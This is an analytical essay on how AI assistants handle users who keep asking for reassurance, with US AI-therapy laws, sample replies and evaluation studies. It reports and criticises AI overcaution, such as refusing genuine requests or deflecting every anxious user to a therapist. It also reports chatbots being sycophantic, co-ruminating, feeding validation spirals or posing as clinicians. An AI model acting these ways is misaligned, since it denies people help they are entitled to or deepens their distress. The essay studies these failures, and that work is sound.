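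She might also turn to a less careful product. *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and psychotherapy by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a lawsuit over a Character.AI chatbot that played a psychologist. The suit alleges that when a boy with autism asked for the chatbot's opinion about a conflict with his parents, it replied that his whole childhood seemed to have been stolen from him and asked whether he felt it was too late to get it back. JCOTS describes another suit, which Pennsylvania's medical board brought in May 2026 over a Character.AI chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry." These are allegations about extreme cases, and neither involves a user whom a more careful assistant had turned away. But they do show that a user looking for a more agreeable chatbot can end up with one that is dangerous.

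Woebot, one of the better-known alternatives to general assistants, closed its consumer app in 2025. The chatbot was designed to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy with scripted replies, and the app had served about 1.5 million people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the closure to problems with federal marketing authorisation and competition from general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. For users who can't get a therapist, a general assistant may be the only support available. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* similarly argues that people will keep turning to chatbots despite legal bans while therapists are in short supply.

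On its own, though, the displacement argument would justify a sixtieth reading as easily as a sixth. Its strength depends on what the user does instead. Refusing works if Maya asks a colleague who knows her manager, or gets bored and goes to lunch, but it backfires if she spends the evening with a chatbot that agrees with her worst fears. Nobody appears to have measured how often each happens.

An assistant has more influence over whether she leaves at all. If it declines another reading but still helps her decide what to say to her manager, she has less reason to go elsewhere. Refusing to discuss the subject at all removes the useful part of the conversation along with the harmful part.

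### When acceptance becomes another ritual

Maya might also welcome the suggestion and then use it the way she used the readings. Suppose the assistant tells her that she can leave the question open and still have a good afternoon. She feels better, but an hour later she comes back to ask whether it's really all right not to know. She is now using "It's all right not to know" for reassurance, as she used "It wasn't rude" before, and the relief will probably fade just as fast.

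A user could also use acceptance to try to get rid of a thought. She notices "That sounded rude," waits for it to pass, and checks ten minutes later whether it has gone. Checking brings the thought back, which may strengthen her belief that she can't control her thinking. Detached mindfulness is not supposed to involve suppressing thoughts, but someone who has read two sentences about it may not know the difference between the two. Telling her to "stop spiraling" is worse, because it practically tells her to suppress the thought.

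Worry postponement can have a similar problem. If Maya puts off the worry until six o'clock and then spends an hour questioning the assistant, she is still performing the ritual, just at a more convenient time.

These failures are inferred from the theories behind the techniques, not from studies of assistants. The best safeguard is to judge a phrase by what the user does after reading it. If Maya goes back to her report with the thought still in her head, the phrase has helped. If she asks for it again, the assistant should treat it as reassurance, however therapeutic it sounds.

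### Laws on AI therapy

A reply that borrows from therapy could also create legal problems. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each.

The Act might apply to an assistant's reply to Maya because it defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" could cover a great deal. If a developer trains an assistant to recognise rumination and respond with worry postponement, a regulator could argue that the developer is offering such a service. IDFPR, the state's professional regulator, describes the law broadly in its press release *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025),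 saying it prohibits anyone from using AI for "mental health and therapeutic decision-making."

Other parts of the Act support the opposite reading. Its stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy, and Maya was seeking an opinion on an email. It exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, but doesn't specify whether a personalised conversation counts as "materials." Its exemption for peer support doesn't cover an assistant, because it applies only to individuals with lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use.

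Two of the Act's restrictions apply to licensed professionals who use AI in their work, so they wouldn't directly cover a general-purpose assistant that nobody is using to treat a patient. The first concerns "therapeutic communication." The Act lists reassurance and empathy as examples, but only in a clinical or professional setting. The second bars the use of AI to "detect emotions or mental states," which sounds like it would include detecting rumination.

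Nevada's law, as quoted in NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, prohibits AI that a provider has "specifically programmed" to deliver what would be professional mental health care if a person did it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *nevada passes law limiting ai use for mental and behavioral healthcare* (2025), a law firm's summary, such care means services for diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illness or an emotional or behavioural disorder. The law probably doesn't cover an ordinary assistant, but it is less clear whether it covers a feature built to interrupt compulsive reassurance seeking.

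Lists of state laws on AI therapy and mental health chatbots differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), written for an app company, covers only laws available on official sites. It omits Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which regulates mental health chatbots without banning them. The table shows Moen's six states, with an interpretation of how each law might apply to a general-purpose assistant.

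| State | Status | Main rule | When it might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | In force May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies can't sell what users type | The product counts as a mental health chatbot |
| Nevada | In force July 2025 | No AI specifically programmed to provide mental health care, or presented as a therapist | A developer builds a feature to treat or prevent a disorder |
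| Illinois | In force August 2025 | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | The reply counts as a service to improve mental health |
| Rhode Island | In force June 2026 | Almost the same structure as Illinois | Probably the same as in Illinois |
| Vermont | Passed June 2026 | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | The reply counts as therapy |
| Tennessee | In force July 2026 | No advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Marketing suggests that the assistant can do a therapist's job |

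California nearly joined them. Its legislature passed SB 903 with one vote against, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July would have barred companies from purporting to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots. It defined psychotherapy as services to "diagnose, or treat" a disorder and left out the word "improve," which Illinois's definition includes. A suggestion to leave a worry until six o'clock would therefore have been easier to defend than in Illinois.

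More chatbot laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Many concern companion chatbots, and Moen lists twelve companion chatbot laws in eleven states that require a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. An assistant that dismissed suicidal thoughts as repetitive thinking would be dangerous whether or not these laws applied to it.

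The therapy laws also give designers an incentive to have the assistant keep working on the stated problem. A clear explanation may help a technique work, but the more openly an assistant explains that it has noticed signs of rumination and is suggesting a technique from metacognitive therapy, the more its reply resembles therapy. Interpreting the email for Maya a sixth time carries much less legal risk, even if it is more likely to keep her worrying.

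## Choosing and wording a reply

An assistant that suspects Maya is ruminating has options between reading her whole email a sixth time and refusing to discuss it. A designer can order these replies by how far each departs from what she asked for, so that the assistant uses the more intrusive ones only when milder ones haven't helped or the evidence of rumination has become stronger. The order below draws on the treatments and risks already described, but nobody appears to have tested it as a sequence.

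### Six kinds of reply

The least intrusive reply is a full answer. Every first request deserves one, however anxious it sounds, and the answer should cover the part that frightens the user, including any real weakness. Some therapists handle reassurance similarly. In *ChatOCD*, an article from the US mental health provider Sheppard Pratt, a therapist explains that patients would probably hear early in treatment that intrusive thoughts are common, but not every time they asked.

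If the user still has something to decide or do, the assistant can answer and then suggest one concrete next step. It should suggest only one because a list gives the user more to compare, and comparing options kept Aboujaoude's patient planning each business trip for hours. For Maya, the step might be choosing a first sentence for tomorrow's conversation with her manager.

The next step shouldn't help the user avoid what she fears. In *Should A Chatbot Ever Refuse To Reassure You*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, one of the hosts, an emergency physician, describes telling Google's Gemini that she was nervous about germs. Gemini gave sensible advice about handwashing and weighed the risks of taking the subway to a show. When she said she didn't think she should go at all, it told her it was fine to change her mind and suggested finding something closer to home. The suggestion was concrete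 and easy to follow, but it would have taught an anxious user nothing about the subway.

When the assistant has already answered fully and nothing relevant has changed, it can refer back to that answer in a sentence and say what new fact would change it. The user still gets an answer, so this reply does little harm if the assistant has misread her. She also learns which facts matter. The assistant should name events that would reach her anyway, such as a letter or a complaint. If it tells Maya its view would change "if she seems cold," Maya will spend the afternoon watching for coldness.

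After several requests with no new facts, the assistant can point out the repetition. It should describe the conversation ("We've gone over this email five times today"), not Maya's state of mind. It can then ask what she knows now that she didn't know after the first answer. This is better than asking whether more analysis is helping, because brief relief may lead her to say yes.

If she agrees that the analysis isn't helping, and nothing needs doing before the evening, the assistant can suggest postponing the analysis or trying an acceptance exercise. It should explain why in one sentence and leave the choice to her.

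The most intrusive reply is to decline further reassurance while staying in the conversation. It fits best when the user has asked for it in advance, but it may also fit when she has confirmed that nothing has happened and that the answers soon stop helping. The assistant should say what it won't do, why, and what it will still help with. The Code & Cure hosts compare this to a parent who says that the family has had this conversation three times and it is over. That parent will still be at dinner and will hear about anything new, whereas an assistant has to tell the user explicitly that she can come back with news.

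The assistant doesn't have to use all six, and it should return to a full answer when a relevant new fact comes up. It also shouldn't wait too long to change course. *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (Goichman-Magril, 2026) describes research on 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbot models, in which supportive replies could gradually reinforce a mistaken belief or an unhealthy dependence. When the researchers replaced one reply at the point of escalation with a more measured one, the later exchanges improved. This suggests that one well-timed reply can change how a chatbot behaves for the rest of a conversation. It doesn't show how Maya would feel, because the users were simulated and the most worrying conversations involved psychosis or mania.

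### When an option is worth the risk

The previous section compared the harm from each kind of mistake to find a threshold for declining. The same method works for the milder replies. Suppose that, compared with another full answer, a milder reply brings benefit *B* if the user is ruminating and does harm *C* if she isn't. If *p* is the probability that she is ruminating, the expected gain is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

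For illustration, asking whether more analysis is helping might have a benefit of 1 and a harm of only 0.25, because a user with a real problem loses a few seconds and can mention the problem in her reply. The threshold for asking is then 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Declining might have a benefit of 2 but a harm of 8, so its threshold is 8/10, or 80%.

The imaginary detector was right 33% of the time when it used one sign and 71% of the time when it used two independent signs. Both rates are high enough to justify asking but too low to justify declining. The table shows the expected gain over giving another full answer at these and some other probabilities.

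| Probability that she is ruminating | Gain from asking | Gain from declining |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (one sign) | 0.2 | −4.7 |
| 38% (two signs with a shared cause) | 0.2 | −4.2 |
| 71% (two independent signs) | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

At a probability of 80%, declining is only as good as a sixth reading, and asking is clearly better than both. With these values, declining becomes better than asking only when the probability reaches about 89%. A designer who compared each option only with a full answer would therefore have the assistant decline at too low a probability.

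The user's answer to the question also changes the probability that they are ruminating. Suppose that 90% of ruminating users would answer "No, nothing has happened," compared with 30% of the others. If the probability starts at 33%, that answer raises it to 60%, while news of a letter or a complaint lowers it to about 7%. If it starts at 71%, "nothing has happened" raises it to about 88%. Declining is then better than giving another full answer, and asking the same question again would be much less useful than it was the first time.

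All these values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The harm from a mistake will also differ between users. If declining could contribute to someone losing her job, a designer might set *C* at 50 instead of 8, which raises the threshold to 96%. The rule is most useful for checking whether an assistant's caution matches the possible harm, and assistants don't need to calculate it during a conversation.

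### Suicide risk, medical urgency and deadlines

Before the assistant considers whether a user is ruminating, it should check for signs of suicide risk, a possibly urgent medical problem, or a deadline. If it finds any of these, it shouldn't consider rumination at all.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version includes an example in which a US user writes that they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves (OpenAI, 2025). The first part is a sweeping self-judgement, so an assistant that looked for rumination first could misread the whole message. OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge the user's pain, encourage them to contact someone they trust and provide crisis numbers. It treats a bare referral to a therapist, a reminder to be positive and a change of subject as violations. Suggesting that the user postpone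 the thought until six o'clock would be a similar mistake. The assistant should take the message just as seriously even if the user has said the same thing before.

Medical questions are harder because people with health anxiety may ask about the same symptom many times. The assistant should judge urgency by the symptom, not by the number of requests. If a doctor has examined a woman's headaches and nothing has changed, the assistant can remind her what the doctor said. If today's headache is sudden and severe, it should tell her to get medical help now, even if she has asked about headaches every day for a month.

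If the user has a deadline, the assistant should help with whatever is due before commenting on how often the user has asked. This applies to a benefits appeal or a court date as well as to the twin's written response.

### Sample replies to Maya

In her first message, Maya asks whether the email she sent this morning sounds rude. The assistant should answer the question:

> No, it's brief and direct. "As I mentioned on Monday" could sound slightly impatient to someone who was already annoyed, but you explain why you need the figures, and most people would take it as an ordinary request. You don't need to do anything about it. If you'd like to be warmer, you could thank her when she sends them.

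This reply deals with the phrase most likely to bother Maya. It doesn't mention anxiety, because one question is no reason to. Compare a poor version:

> It's perfect, and I'm sure she appreciated it! You're obviously a very considerate person. Would you like me to check each sentence for hidden tones?

In the first sentence, the assistant claims to know how the manager reacted and doesn't address the awkward phrase. In the second, it brings up Maya's character, though the conversation was about an email. The offer at the end suggests there may be hidden tones to find and encourages her to start analyzing again.

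Her third message reports that the manager has replied with "Noted" and asks whether that changes anything. A good answer is short:

> I still think the email is polite. "Noted" shows she's read it, but not what she thought of it. Has she said anything else about it, or is there something you need to do next?

The assistant considers the new fact, explains why it changes little, and gives Maya an opening to mention anything more serious. The poor version sounds more thorough:

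> One-word replies can be a sign of irritation, and the full stop makes this one a little colder. But she may just be busy. You could compare it with how she usually writes to you.

Each sentence is defensible, so this reply is harder to recognise as bad than flattery would be. But Maya can't find out which interpretation is right by thinking about it, and she may not have noticed the full stop until the assistant pointed it out. If she follows the suggestion at the end, she will be searching old emails for signs of danger.

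By the sixth message ("Are you sure it wasn't rude? Why do I always come across like this?"), the assistant can combine several of the milder options:

> I can't be sure how she took it, and neither of us can judge from one email how you always come across. We've gone over it five times today, and I still think it's polite. Has she criticised it, or has anyone complained? If so, I'd look at it again. If not, would it be more useful to work out what you'll say to her tomorrow?

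Maya still gets the assistant's opinion, which reassures her a little. A therapist treating her for OCD might leave it out. The assistant includes it because she hasn't agreed to treatment and because the assistant may have misjudged her.

Suppose she says that nothing has happened, admits that each answer helps for only a few minutes, and asks again. The assistant now has a better case for declining:

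> I'm not going to answer that again, because you've told me the answers stop helping after a few minutes. If something happens, we'll look at it properly. I can also help you plan what to say tomorrow, or we can talk about something else.

A poor reply to the sixth message might read:

> You're spiralling. This is reassurance seeking, which is a common symptom of OCD. Take a breath and let the thought go. I can't discuss this email any further.

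The reply hints at a diagnosis without good evidence and encourages Maya to suppress the thought. "I can't" is untrue, since the assistant is choosing not to. The reply also rules out the whole subject, so if HR writes to her tomorrow, she may assume the assistant won't discuss that either.

### A sample reply to the twin

The twin's last message also begins "Are you sure it wasn't rude?", but she adds that her written response is due on Friday and that she has to say whether she accepts the complaint. She needs a more critical reading than Maya did:

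> An investigator might see it as impatient. "As I mentioned on Monday" is the weakest part, and "Please send them by Thursday" gives your manager a deadline. In your favour, you explain why you need the figures and you don't insult anyone. Before you say whether you accept the complaint, I'd check exactly what the letter accuses you of and which policy it cites. I'd also contact your union or an employment adviser today, if you have access to one. If you paste in the allegation with the names removed, I can help you draft your response.

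This gives her something to do before Friday and points her to someone who can advise on her rights. It also fits the October 2025 Model Spec, in which OpenAI asks models to give people useful information on legal matters and recommend a qualified professional when appropriate.

The poor version would be reasonable advice for Maya:

> You've asked about this several times, and another reading won't make you certain. Could you set it aside until six and see how you feel then?

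Both sentences are polite, and the first is true. But the twin only needs to know how the email might look to an investigator, not to be certain. Following the suggestion would also take an afternoon out of her short week.

### Instructions given in advance

Maya could also tell the assistant beforehand how she wants it to respond. If she has asked it not to keep reassuring her, its declining to reassure her is less likely to feel like a rejection, because she knows the reason and can say when it doesn't apply. Her consent therefore lowers *C* in the decision rule.

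The therapist in the Sheppard Pratt article suggests asking an assistant to remember that the user has OCD, much as a therapist might coach a patient's relatives. The recommended standing instruction, which ChatGPT worded, includes "Please do not give reassurance, certainty, or probability estimates" and a request to redirect the user gently toward exposure and response prevention or tolerating uncertainty. For a single question, a user can ask for an explanation of a topic without reassurance, or for help spotting possible compulsions without being told whether the fear is true.

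This is one therapist's practical advice, not evidence that such instructions work. The therapist warns that users may have to repeat them because the assistant doesn't always retain details. A product that offers this feature should let users see which instructions are active, because a user who wrongly thinks hers is active could find that it isn't when she most needs it.

The recommended wording is also too broad for many users. If the twin had saved it, the assistant might refuse to estimate how an investigator would read her email. Maya could write a narrower rule that doesn't disclose a diagnosis:

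> If I ask whether an email I've already sent was rude, answer once. After that, remind me of this rule and ask what I want to do next. Ignore the rule if something new has happened, if I have a deadline, or if anyone's health or safety may be at risk. Ask me in a month whether I still want it.

The therapist also recommends that users pause before typing and ask themselves three questions: Does this feel urgent? Am I trying to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling? Am I more distressed than curious? Answering mostly yes suggests that they are about to use the assistant compulsively. Maya might find these questions useful, but an assistant shouldn't use them to decide whom to help, because the twin would probably answer yes to all three.

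An assistant also shouldn't copy everything a good therapist does. This therapist sometimes answers a patient who fears being a bad person by sarcastically agreeing. The joke works because the patient knows the therapist and has learned why reassurance doesn't help. Without that background, someone reading the same reply from a chatbot late at night might take it literally.

### When a user changes her mind

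Suppose Maya saves her rule on Monday, and on Tuesday night she writes, "Forget the rule. Just tell me it wasn't rude." She wrote the rule for moments like this one, but she is also a competent adult giving a clear instruction.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person if they conflict. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant. This suggests that "Forget the rule" should cancel Maya's rule, but a plain "Was it rude?" shouldn't, because that is the question the rule covers.

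The assistant can check once that she means it by asking, "On Monday you asked me not to keep answering this. Do you want to drop that rule, or keep it for tonight?" If she drops it, the assistant should give her its honest opinion briefly and without a lecture. It shouldn't make the answer vague to discourage her, because she wouldn't know she was getting a worse answer.

One extra message is a weak barrier for someone who feels compelled to ask. Maya can make it stronger, for example by having any change to the rule take effect the next morning. The rule's exceptions should still apply at once, so that she can discuss a letter from HR without waiting until morning. If she drops the rule every night and restores it every morning, the assistant could mention this during the day and ask whether a different rule would suit her better.

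### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants its models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that standard, neither a sixth identical reading nor an unexplained refusal does much for Maya.

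Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new example close to her situation, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. OpenAI wants the model to raise such considerations and help the user think, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. It also warns against models that aim for immediate approval or privately decide what someone "really" wants.

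In Maya's case, this supports asking whether more analysis is helping, and counts against declining just because the assistant expects her to be grateful later. But the user in the example is still deciding whether to send an email, while Maya sent hers this morning. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. An honest answer that a user keeps requesting would be a good difficult case to add.

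Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the updated Spec, models also shouldn't flatter people by telling them what they seem to want to hear. This rule would stop an assistant from changing its verdict because Maya pushed back, but not from repeating an honest verdict indefinitely.

Under new guidance on context, as Mowshowitz describes it, models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it, and work it in silently or naturally where possible. But if an assistant silently gave Maya shorter answers because it remembered Monday's conversation, she wouldn't know to tell it that Tuesday was different. So when a memory is the reason for withholding something, the assistant should tell the user.

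The October 2025 version has more detailed advice on mental health. Under it, models should acknowledge feelings without judgement, avoid diagnoses and "unrealistic reassurances," and never change or quit the conversation. They can still decline one question while continuing to help. But the mental health section doesn't mention rumination or a user who keeps asking the same thing. "I think it's polite" is realistic reassurance every time the assistant says it, and any harm comes from the repetition.

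Two other instructions in that section are awkward for an assistant dealing with rumination. The first is that models should help users explore what they are experiencing instead of trying to fix the problem. If Maya then explores why she always feels this way, the conversation could resemble the rumination task that worsened low-mood students' mood. The second is that models should not recommend specific treatments, and it is unclear whether suggesting that she postpone a worry until six o'clock would count as one.

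Some examples elsewhere in the 2025 version are more helpful. In one, titled "User asks for reassurance," the user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved reply is a cheerful yes, which is a good model for answering a first request. In another, a user asks whether to break up with a partner. In the approved reply, the assistant leaves the decision to the user and asks when things started to change and what was happening at the time. Those questions are concrete in Watkins's sense and would suit Maya better than an open invitation to explore her feelings.

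Anthropic relies less on specific rules. In its summary of the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that models need to understand the reasons for their guidance to use good judgement in new situations. It wants Claude to speak frankly and from genuine care, and to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them." An assistant following this guidance would tell Maya frankly that it has nothing to add, then treat her as an adult by giving her another reading if she still wants one.

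If these aims conflict with avoiding harm, Anthropic generally puts avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. This priority doesn't settle which reply would harm Maya, since both a sixth reading and a refusal might. The summary doesn't cover reliance or rumination, although the constitution gives more detailed guidance.

OpenAI treats emotional reliance as a safety issue, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for it alongside those for mental health. But someone can ruminate with an assistant without relying on it emotionally, and Maya may have no interest in the assistant beyond this one email.

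Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so a developer who wants an assistant to handle a sixth request consistently would be unwise to rely on such general values. OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within its limits. A developer could therefore instruct the assistant to answer the first request fully, ask about new events and deadlines before commenting on repetition, and decline only if the user agrees or has confirmed that nothing has changed and that the answers aren't helping.

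## Testing whether an assistant responds well

A developer who gives an assistant such instructions needs to know whether it follows them and whether users are better off when it does. Simulated users can help answer the first question, and several research teams have built tests that come close to measuring this. The second question requires a trial with real people, which nobody appears to have run.

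### SIM-VAIL

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a vulnerable user, another reply as the chatbot under test, and a third score the replies. This method, SIM-VAIL, produced the 810 simulated conversations mentioned earlier.

Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or becoming dependent on the chatbot. This gave 30 profiles. Each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The simulated user tried to provoke a harmful reply, and the conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that it had succeeded.

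The judge model scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk, including sycophancy, reinforcing distorted beliefs and taking part in reassurance loops. Most of the published results use a broad rating of "concerning behavior."

Users with OCD received the least concerning replies of the five groups, and requests for reassurance drew less concerning replies than any other aim. The main exceptions among users with OCD were those who tried to depend on the chatbot and those who wanted help making their rituals more efficient. This is mildly good news for someone like Maya, but the scale also had to cover chatbots that encouraged delusions or self-harm. Compared with that, telling her for the sixth time that her email is polite will look harmless, even if it keeps her worrying.

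Concern rose as conversations went on, though more gradually for OCD than for psychosis or mania. For this analysis, the judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so the rise means the replies themselves got worse. These scores don't capture harm that comes only from repetition, which is the risk in Maya's conversation. The judge's separate scores for whole conversations could in principle reflect that harm.

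Ten exchanges may also be too few. In real conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found a cluster of compulsive reassurance seeking that ran from 10 to more than 200 exchanges. Claude often told these users that they were seeking reassurance, and many agreed but kept asking. Pointing out the pattern may still help some users, because conversations in which it worked would probably have ended too soon to be included in the cluster.

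In the experiment described earlier, Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote a single reply, the first to score at least 7 for concern. The improvement lasted through all five exchanges they followed, but it averaged only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

The nine models came out between May 2024 and September 2025, and newer models have replaced them. Among the nine, newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. The ranking is therefore out of date, but researchers can still use the method on current models.

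### What clinicians' disagreement implies

Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the judge model by asking 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges, each with one user message and one reply. When two doctors rated the same reply, their scores correlated at only 0.41, so one doctor's rating accounted for about 17% of the variation in another's. The correlation between a doctor's scores and the judge model's was 0.49.

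Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as a second clinician. That is a fair reading, but a second clinician may be a low standard. If individual clinicians' ratings are very noisy, a consistent model can match one clinician better than another clinician does and still be wrong about many replies.

The doctors also had a difficult task because their instructions listed "excessive reassurance" as a concern, but they couldn't see whether the user was asking for the first time or the sixth. Most of those who gave a specialty were family or general doctors, not mental health specialists. A psychiatrist who rated whole conversations agreed much more closely with the judge (0.73), but had helped design the test.

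When two judge models from different companies scored whole conversations, their scores correlated at 0.91. This shows that the scores don't depend much on the choice of judge. The scores could still be wrong, because the models may share assumptions that many clinicians would dispute.

A test therefore shouldn't treat one clinician's preferred reply as the correct answer. Several replies to Maya may be acceptable. Raters will probably agree more often on narrow questions, such as whether a reply raised a new fear, than on how "safe" it was. Averaging several raters' scores also makes the result more reliable. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.41, the average of six raters' scores would have an estimated reliability of about 0.8, using a standard formula.

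Rubrics can disagree as much as clinicians do. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes the case of a teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone and already has a medical appointment. She asks for reassurance instead of problem-solving, and says that reassurance helps for "maybe twelve minutes." GPT-4.1 agreed with her that repeating kind, true things is sometimes the best anyone can do. It scored 9.0 on a measure called "advice restraint," while GPT-5 scored 4.5.

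A judge looking for reassurance loops might have preferred GPT-5. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which also used simulated conversations, counts absolute reassurance and promises of zero risk as violations, and found that they were the most common kind. Both rubrics are defensible. The teacher has already taken the useful step of booking an appointment, so more advice might not help her, but a guarantee that the lump is harmless wouldn't help either.

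### The missing penalty for refusing

The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* defines all of SIM-VAIL's dimensions, and none of the 13 for mental health specifically penalises a chatbot for refusing a genuine request. The closest, "Stigma / invalidation," covers shaming users, dismissing their distress or treating normal emotions as an illness. It might apply to "You're spiralling," but probably not to a polite refusal to help the twin.

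The judge scored "Overrefusal," but only as one of 26 other dimensions outside the mental health analysis. The simulated users also couldn't have tested it well. Weilnhammer and colleagues included psychologically healthy users for comparison, but gave them everyday difficulties such as putting off an awkward email. None of the users' instructions described someone facing a disciplinary hearing. An assistant that sent every anxious user to a therapist could therefore get excellent scores.

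*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) comes closer to scoring both mistakes. It labels replies to health worries that refuse to answer, and also those that encourage "what if" thinking, recommend unnecessary medical visits or suggest symptom checks that could feed anxiety. It treats direct reassurance as neutral, because reassurance can bring relief but may also have a downside. Similar labels would work for worries about emails, relationships or money.

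### Co-rumination in simulated therapy

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), at Northeastern University and Harvard Medical School, studied longer relationships in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*. They created 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder and planned four weekly sessions for each patient-therapist pair. The "therapists" included ChatGPT, Gemini, a Character.AI psychologist, a deliberately harmful chatbot and, for comparison, an educational booklet. After each session, a model updated the patient's state of mind and wrote an account of the patient's following week.

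Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because many simulated patients dropped out and some died by suicide. The researchers counted episodes of "severe psychological decompensation," in which a patient lost touch with reality or became severely dissociated.

| Condition | Episodes of severe decompensation | All adverse outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI psychologist | 13 | 268 |
| ChatGPT with a therapy prompt | 12 | 362 |
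| ChatGPT without the prompt | 7 | 217 |
| Booklet | 4 | 489 |
| Gemini with the therapy prompt | 2 | 262 |

Steenstra and colleagues did a quick thematic analysis of the flagged transcripts and identified co-rumination as the main driver. In one transcript, a patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and the Character.AI chatbot suggested moving sideways along the wall. The patient asked what would happen if the rock were smooth, then if there were no wall. Each time, the chatbot tried to solve the problem within the metaphor, which kept getting bleaker. By the end, the patient said there was no "me" left.

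This is a plausible extreme version of answering a worried user's "what ifs" one by one. But the booklet also had four episodes, which co-rumination can't explain. It also had the most adverse outcomes, even though it was a standard guide to drinking from a US government institute. The simulated patients may have tended to get worse unless something in the conversation prevented it. One clinician who reviewed the transcripts also thought some showed two AIs "stuck in a loop with one another," which might not happen with a human patient.

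Adverse outcomes were higher when ChatGPT had the therapy prompt than when it didn't. The prompt told the model to use motivational interviewing, a well-established counselling method for changing habits, and to follow a crisis protocol. Telling an assistant to behave like a therapist may therefore make outcomes worse, so developers should test the instruction before relying on it.

### TherapyProbe

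*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) used a simulated patient to search for conversations that went wrong. At each turn, the software chose the patient's next move, such as asking for validation or becoming more distressed, and concentrated on the sequences most likely to lead to a failure. It tested three small, open-source mental health chatbots. All three had done fairly well on a test of single messages about suicide, giving appropriate crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time.

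The search found 67 routes to failure. The most common type, accounting for 19 of them, was the "validation spiral," in which a chatbot keeps telling a hopeless user that the feeling is understandable but never offers another perspective or a way to cope. The user becomes more hopeless even though each reply sounds kind. Three mental health practitioners independently found the sample transcripts of this pattern concerning. Because the software was looking for failures, the count doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

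Chandra and colleagues used their findings to list 23 failure patterns. One is "Rumination Facilitation," in which a chatbot encourages long discussion of negative events without moving toward problem-solving or acceptance. Another is "Premature Problem-Solving," in which it offers solutions before it understands the problem. An assistant can therefore fail by changing course too late or too early. They also recommend requiring a new perspective or a coping suggestion after a set number of validating replies. That rule might help Maya, but it could make the assistant interrupt the twin while she is still explaining what the letter says.

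### What simulated users can't show

The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine. But a message can sound human even if a real person would have reacted differently to the assistant's previous reply.

One SIM-VAIL profile for a user seeking reassurance included an instruction to ask for repeated confirmation "whenever doubt reappears." A model with that instruction will probably keep asking however good the reply is, so the simulation can't show which reply would have helped Maya stop. Unlike Maya, the model also feels no relief that could reward it for asking, and it has no manager to talk to the next day.

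Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the underlying models without the memory, extra instructions and safeguards that consumer apps may add, so the apps may behave differently.

Simulations are better at revealing bad behaviour than at proving that an assistant is safe. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient that he is worthless, a developer has good reason to fix it before a real patient hears the same thing. Steenstra and colleagues treat their method as a check before human testing, and say that passing it isn't enough to prove an assistant is safe.

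### A test with matched pairs

The missing test would pair each ruminating user with someone who writes similarly but has a real problem, as with Maya and her twin. A useful test might have 100 pairs covering work, health, relationships, money and study.

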